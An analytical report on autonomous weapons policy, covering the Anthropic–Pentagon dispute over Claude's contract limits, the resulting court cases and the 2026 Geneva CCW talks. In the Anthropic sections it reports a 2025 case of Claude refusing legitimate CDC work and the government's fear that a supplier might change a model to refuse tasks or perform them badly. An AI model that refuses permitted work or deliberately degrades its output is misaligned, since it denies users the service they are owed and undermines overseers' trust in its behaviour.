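In a letter to Hegseth a week later, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego asked how a faster process would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. Gallego (2026) also warned that if an autonomous weapon killed people in an allied country, the ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

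A Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. For the rules to bind the Pentagon, both chambers would have to pass the same text, and the president would normally have to sign it.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's language model, Claude, in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a good relationship at first. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for this work to allow uses such as offensive cyber operations, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance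 of Americans.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In autumn 2025 Pentagon officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that similar wording be added to every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In that post, Michael is also one of the three officials who would approve an autonomous weapon for development.

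Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the government acted quickly:

- On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.
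- On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage.
- On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Claude was reportedly still part of Maven when the war with Iran began, the day after Trump's announcement. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it.

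### What each side argued

Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. A better model might eventually remove that objection. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". For instance, an agency might lawfully hold a person's travel records, purchases and social media posts, but lack the staff to combine such records for millions of people. A language model could do that work, so a promise to stay within the law would give little protection.

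Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. Anthropic said it had never objected to any particular operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government's main argument was about authority. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey the company's terms of service "instead of our Constitution". Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto. On this view, voters elect a president to run the armed forces, Congress sets the legal limits, and a software company should not add more.

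The government also argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic, because a company that opposed how the Pentagon used its model might change a later version to refuse certain tasks or do them badly. Thayer (2026) makes a milder version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump. Thayer says that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the armed forces can't base their plans on a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

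The government's briefs repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model can refuse legitimate work, but it is poor evidence of sabotage.

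The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer on autonomous weapons than their public argument suggests. The Pentagon's directive already requires tests that an unreliable model should fail, so officials who applied it strictly would presumably keep Claude out of such weapons for the same reason Anthropic gave. They disagreed about who should decide whether a model is reliable enough. Allowing "all lawful uses" would leave that decision entirely to the Pentagon, whose directive permits autonomous weapons and allows a waiver of the senior review.

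### Two courts disagree

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the government had relied on two different procurement laws.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly all claims | The Pentagon |
| Main reason | The government was punishing a critic | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude |
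| What it affects | The wider ban, including contractors' unrelated business | Claude's use in Pentagon systems and defence work |

The California judge found the government's evidence "slim". The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and did not dispute that Anthropic had no secret access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Officials had also behaved as if they wanted the product. They had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it and had continued negotiating after the ban, and they were discussing work with Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but ruled that it could not retaliate against one for its opinions or impose such penalties without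 a hearing.

The appeals court in Washington was more cautious from the start about interfering. In April it refused to suspend the label while the case continued. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having a court manage the military's AI supply during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas held in the majority opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

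The majority reasonably argues that a buyer who can't inspect a product has to rely more on its maker. But every supplier's model is hard to inspect, so the case against Anthropic rests heavily on its stated objections. A company that puts its limits in a contract is easier to plan around than one that keeps them to itself. The ruling could lead suppliers to keep quiet about their doubts, which would make the Pentagon's software less safe.

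Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). It also said Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, while the California ruling covers the wider ban.

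It is much less clear what other AI companies have agreed to. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Under the January order, their new contracts should allow any lawful use, but neither the order nor Hegseth's remark shows whether any company negotiated exceptions. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, signed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Several technology trade groups and a group of retired senior officers also filed briefs supporting the company.

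### Who should set the limits

Thayer accepts that a company may refuse to sell to the government, but Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. The government holds that only the law and the chain of command should limit what soldiers do with a supplier's product. Anthropic holds that a maker may attach conditions as long as the buyer is free to use another supplier.

Anthropic's case is stronger on weapons than on mass surveillance. It knows a good deal about where Claude fails and can set limits on that basis, as an aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum load. But the Pentagon could run its own tests, and if they showed that Claude was reliable enough, Anthropic's technical argument would be much weaker. The ban on mass surveillance is a judgment about Americans' rights more than about software, and a company has no special authority to make that judgment, though it can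 still reasonably decline to take part.

Trump's June memorandum offers a narrower remedy than blacklisting. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) presents it as a response to the dispute. The memorandum tells agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading vital systems without federal approval. Such a clause directly addresses the fear of sabotage. The Pentagon could reinforce it by testing each new version of a model before installing it, but the clause would not satisfy officials who object to any limit on use.

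Contract terms are a weak way to control autonomous weapons. They cover only one supplier, which may be unable to tell whether the Pentagon is obeying them, and the Pentagon can buy a different model. The directive covers every supplier, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A law would apply to everyone and be harder to change, but it would be slow to pass and might not suit weapons that change every few months. Surveillance of Americans is a better subject for a law, because the rights it would protect don't change with each new model.

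## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's directive binds only American forces. Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing rules on autonomous weapons for every country since 2014, and most participating governments now want a binding treaty. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks, the diplomats agreed only to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument and to decide at the end whether it should be binding.

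### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its rules are in separate protocols on subjects such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each country chooses which to join. Each country would also choose whether to join a protocol on autonomous weapons.

The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, reports that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is roughly right, since the newest protocol, from 2003, mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

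The parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they gave the group three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument", avoiding the word "treaty". The group adopted its text on 4 September 2026, with the United States, Russia and China joining the consensus.

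### What the November conference decided

Bot Mutiny reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding treaty and wanted to negotiate it within a year. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said it settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate". According to the legal news site Jurist, the draft final document that delegates approved gives the expert group two years, after which it will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

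*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots from midway through the conference. Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, which is a looser test than the title suggests. Some of them may not be parties to the convention. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' draft, and 66 of those were parties. Even allowing for non-parties, supporters were clearly a majority of the convention's parties.

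Accounts differ about who opposed them. The Guardian blames Russian objections, Jurist names both the United States and Russia, and a Swissinfo summary in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) says the United States was among the opponents. Turkey had also said on the record in September that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. A change in Russia's position alone would therefore probably not have been enough.

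The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The campaigners are right about the main weakness, because any state that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can block a binding text in 2028. But the group now has to draft something, and Austria and Switzerland had warned against another mandate just to talk.

### What the experts' text covers

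The working definition in *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A United Nations transcript of Israel's remarks shows that by the final session the draft also included the words "with lethal force".

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, read out guidance on interpreting the definition, according to a United Nations transcript from 4 September. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Much like the Pentagon's directive, it excludes a weapon sent against a specific group of targets that people have identified, but covers one that selects its own targets from a whole class.

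The group made several changes before it adopted the text. The table compares the July draft, as the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) summarises it, with what the chair and delegates reported in September.

| Subject | July draft | September |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | No use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | Prohibitions remain, but the chair removed a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing |
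| Human control | "Human judgement and control", with four practical measures | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly; Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance |
| Testing | Tests in realistic and varied conditions; weapons have to be predictable and reliable | People must be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects; France wants more work on how to test |

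Nothing in the text is binding. Where it contains the word "must", Turkey said, it only reflects duties that each state already has.

The chair explained the missing paragraph in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties, so the chair removed the whole paragraph. This shows how hard it is to write rules without deciding whether they are binding, and the group will face the same problem in 2027.

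The longest argument was about when a person has to be in control. Before an attack, people have to judge whether its expected effects would be lawful. The draft's measures let them limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration, but set no maximum area or duration. One proposal for the attack itself was that users should "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation".

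According to a United Nations transcript, Singapore objected, giving the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. Israel supported putting "control" before "human judgment" because the old order could suggest that someone has to control the weapon continuously. Even the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and wants strict limits, agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control of the weapon, though it held that people have to control the weapon's effects. A commander could therefore argue that setting limits before launch is enough, even if nobody can stop the weapon afterwards.

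### A Patriot battery and a jammed drone

A Patriot battery would meet the definition even while its crew approves every launch, because its computer can also select targets and fire by itself. Meeting the definition doesn't make the battery unlawful. A crew that restricts automatic fire to ballistic missiles in a closed zone can anticipate the effects fairly well without approving each shot. Automatic fire would be much harder to justify if an airline route crossed the zone.

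The text would have done less to protect the crew of the British Tornado that a Patriot missile shot down in 2003. The law of war mainly protects civilians and people who can no longer fight, and does little for an army's own pilots. Better testing might have helped the Tornado's crew, but armed forces already have strong reasons to avoid shooting down their own aircraft.

Whether the definition covers a jammed drone depends on what the drone does when the link fails. If the pilot has already locked it onto a truck and it keeps going, a person selected the target, so the drone seems to fall outside the definition. If it starts searching for any vehicle, it falls within the definition, and whoever launched it must be able to anticipate and limit what it might hit. That may be possible over an empty stretch of front with a two-minute limit on the search, but it is hard to see how anyone could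 do it over a city.

As under the Pentagon's directive, a drone with a search mode would count as an autonomous weapon even if its pilots never switched that mode on. One software update could therefore turn a fleet of ordinary drones into autonomous weapons overnight, without changing anything an observer could see.

### Binding rules, voluntary norms or existing law

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons from targeting people. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawfully killing people, including wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police forces or armed groups might also acquire the weapons.

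The only objects the ICRC would let autonomous weapons target are those that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To show the danger of allowing others, it gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. This limit, which was still in the chair's December draft, would also have ruled out the Russian drone whose software looked for propane tanks. Austria says that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way, and Panama says that human control helps establish who is responsible for a war crime.

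The main objection is that the countries most likely to use these weapons can refuse to join. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines faced the same problem in the 1990s. They negotiated their own treaty outside the convention in about a year. Most countries joined and the trade in mines shrank, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and five countries bordering Russia have since withdrawn. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might restrain many armies, but not those now fighting in Ukraine.

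South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them elsewhere, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. That might get around a refusal to start negotiations, though the parties would still have to agree on how to adopt the result.

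The United States prefers voluntary norms. Its best argument is that governments haven't yet worked out enough of the detail. At the preparatory meeting, the American delegate said they still needed to clarify how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. A treaty written too early could settle such questions badly and be very hard to amend. The delegate proposed specialist subgroups, more sessions and voluntary exchanges in which states describe how they apply the law. Governments may be more candid in such exchanges if their answers don't create new obligations. A norm that the United States accepts would also cover one of the largest arsenals in the world.

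But a government can drop a voluntary norm as soon as it becomes inconvenient. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's own directive with only a memorandum. Voluntary norms work best between countries that expect to gain from each other's restraint, and Russia and Ukraine show little sign of expecting that.

Russia argues that existing law is enough. The ban on attacking civilians applies to drones as much as to rifles, and Russia sees no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions. It also says that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, presumably by being more accurate, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The attack in Zaporizhzhia partly supports this view, because deliberately attacking a civilian petrol station was already a war crime. But there was no means of enforcing that law, and a new treaty might lack one too.

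The Russian position is weak because general rules don't tell a commander how long a drone may search or how often its software may be wrong. If every state answers those questions for itself, Russia can call the Zaporizhzhia drone controlled because someone programmed its destination. Jurist reports that most governments at the conference thought the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Many of the missing answers are technical, so the American call for more expert work is sensible, but it is not a reason to rule out eventual binding rules.

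### Inspecting a setting

Arms control is easier when inspectors have physical evidence to check, such as satellite photographs of missile silos or samples from a chemical plant. Human control of a drone is harder to verify, because two drones may have the same airframe, camera and computer even though only one waits for a pilot's approval. The difference may be a single setting that a soldier can change after the inspection.

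Inspectors would have to read the software, compare it with what is installed on the drones and return after every update. Ukrainian and Russian developers change their software too often for that to be practical. Governments would also give away military secrets, since the software could show an enemy how to fool the drone. Turkey said in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

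Investigating attacks afterwards is more realistic. The July draft required traceability, which could mean that a weapon keeps a record of what it detected and why it attacked. An army could protect those records against tampering and show them to investigators after a disputed strike. Such records wouldn't help much if the drone destroyed itself or the army refused to cooperate. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators were able to learn as much as they did mainly because Russia had left the computer unencrypted.

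Compliance with a treaty is hard to verify, but so is compliance with voluntary norms or existing law. Opponents of a treaty can fairly say that a country that obeyed it would be at a disadvantage against one that cheated, but weak verification is more a reason to expect less from all three approaches than to prefer one of them.

### What Washington and Beijing said about human control

Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks recorded this agreement. In China's broader account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

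An agreement between the two largest military powers would matter more than most of what the Geneva delegates wrote, if it existed in a form anyone could check. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it in writing. Bessent's word "involved" is about as vague as the "appropriate" human judgment in the Pentagon's directive. Russia also calls human control important, so agreeing on the phrase commits a government to very little.

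### Twelve years of talks

If the expert group finishes on time at the end of 2028, the talks will have lasted more than fourteen years. A binding protocol would then take effect six months after the 20th country joined.

Small drones are fielded much sooner. The American LUCAS drone entered combat less than eight months after its first public showing, and Russia's autonomous Molniya reportedly went from test flights to mass use in about two months. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics went from a prototype to more than 50,000 guidance modules in about two years, the same amount of time the expert group now has for writing its draft.

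The comparison is a little unfair, because the talks require consensus, while a drone maker can start production without its competitors' agreement. The mine ban also shows that diplomats can work quickly when they don't need consensus. Under its previous mandate, the group met formally for ten days a year. At that pace, it would have 20 days to decide which weapons to ban, how to test the others and whether any of the rules are binding.
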